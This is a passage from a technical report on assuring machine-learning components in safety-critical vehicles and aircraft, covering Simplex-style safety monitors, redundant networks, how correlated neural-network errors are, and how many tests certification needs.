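Cima and colleagues suspect that finding a safe way to recover may be the hardest part of the design. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on a runway may be more dangerous than continuing, and frequent stops would disrupt other traffic. Switching between controllers can also cause unexpected behavior. They add that even a perfect monitor guarantees only that the system detects its failures, so the system could still fail too often to do its job.

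*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, states the assumptions behind this kind of guarantee. In the basic design, a verified safety layer runs beside the learned functions, and the proof assumes that this layer never fails within its verified domain. Knowing which lane an obstacle is in helps the layer judge whether the obstacle is dangerous, but that information comes from the learned functions. Once the safety layer uses it, the paper no longer assumes that the layer is free of faults. It proves that the guarantee still holds if the use of the learned information meets an independence condition, which engineers then have to justify.

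### Redundant networks

Engineers can also give the same task to several components. Delseny and colleagues explain that with two components, a system can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state, while with three, it can continue with the majority's answer. The components should differ, for example in their training data, kind of model, software, sensors or hardware, so that they don't all fail for the same reason.

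The *Runway Sign Classifier* detects airport signs with two networks, so that the system can reach level C while each network needs only level D. The networks have different architectures, programming languages and developers, and were trained on images from different flight simulators. A conventional program compares their outputs and marks the result as invalid if they identify different signs or their bounding boxes overlap too little.

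Dmitriev and colleagues measured the overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and accepted values above 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two equal boxes pass this threshold even when one lies half a width to the side of the other. The threshold reflects how often the networks agree, but the safety argument depends on how often they agree on a wrong answer.

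That frequency depends on whether their errors are related. If two networks each fail with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the covariance of the errors is ρp(1 − p), so

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two networks each fail on one image in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same image once in a million images. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failures 11 times as frequent. With a correlation of 0.6, both fail on 6 of every 10,000 images, so the second network removes less than half of the first network's failures.

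The table shows how many tests developers would have to run to support a limit of 1 joint failure in 100,000 uses. These numbers apply if developers know the correlation, the tests are independent and neither network fails a test. Each network gets half of the permitted 5% risk of a wrong conclusion.

| Correlation between errors | Highest failure rate allowed per network | Clean tests needed per network |
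|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 316 | 1,170 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,100 | 4,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 25,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 60,000 | 221,000 |

Testing the pair directly would need 300,000. Redundancy saves a great deal of testing if the errors are independent, but little if they are strongly correlated.

### How correlated are the errors of neural networks?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, estimated how many test images a car's perception system would need. Drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million kilometers per fatal accident, which gives 25 billion images at one every 10 meters. Statistical confidence triples that number, requiring the car to be ten times safer than a human driver multiplies it by ten, and allowing perception to cause only half of the accidents doubles it, for a total of 1.5 trillion.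 Less favorable assumptions at each step raise the total to 23,000 trillion.

| Design | Test images, favorable assumptions | Test images, unfavorable assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent systems | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Three independent systems | 1.5 million | 2 billion |
| Two systems, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three systems, correlation 0.01 | 5 billion | 94 trillion |

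They then measured how strongly the errors of paired networks were correlated on simple tasks. For reading handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. For small color pictures of animals and vehicles, it was about 0.74 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. That result weakens the case for designs that rely on different architectures and programming languages, although the networks were small and the tasks far easier than finding a runway.

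Training the networks to make different errors reduced the correlation on letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25. Using different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and radar, might work even better, but Gottschalk and colleagues did not test this. They conclude that the correlations they found would reduce the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

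The correlation was highest where it does the most harm. In the eighth of the images on which the networks were most confident, it was practically 1, even with separate training images and different architectures. In the least confident eighth, it was about 0.25. A program that compares two outputs would therefore catch many of the uncertain errors but almost none of the confident ones. (Some of the confident errors may have been wrong labels.)

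Developers can't assume a low correlation either. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For the limit of 1 in 100,000, developers would need to show a correlation below about 0.003, which takes roughly 270,000 to 380,000 samples. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in 1993.

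Newer evidence comes mostly from software written by AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Ron and others in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, by Nogueira and others, combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. The result depended much more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that models from different companies may share training data and be derived from the same earlier models, and recommends measuring again how correlated their failures are after every update.

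For image models, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two metrics for systems that combine several detectors, and reports that the metrics help designers choose between such systems. Such metrics could replace guesses about diversity among detectors with measurements, but those measurements still come from a sample of images.

Separate networks built to the same specification also share its omissions. The data requirements for the *Runway Sign Classifier* list three American airports, four kinds of weather, and dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk, but not night. If the aircraft taxis at night, or at an airport with unfamiliar signs, both networks will be operating in conditions that their training data were not required to include. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* likewise argues that in software, combining different models can restore some independence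 for mistakes in carrying out a specification, but not for mistakes in the specification itself.
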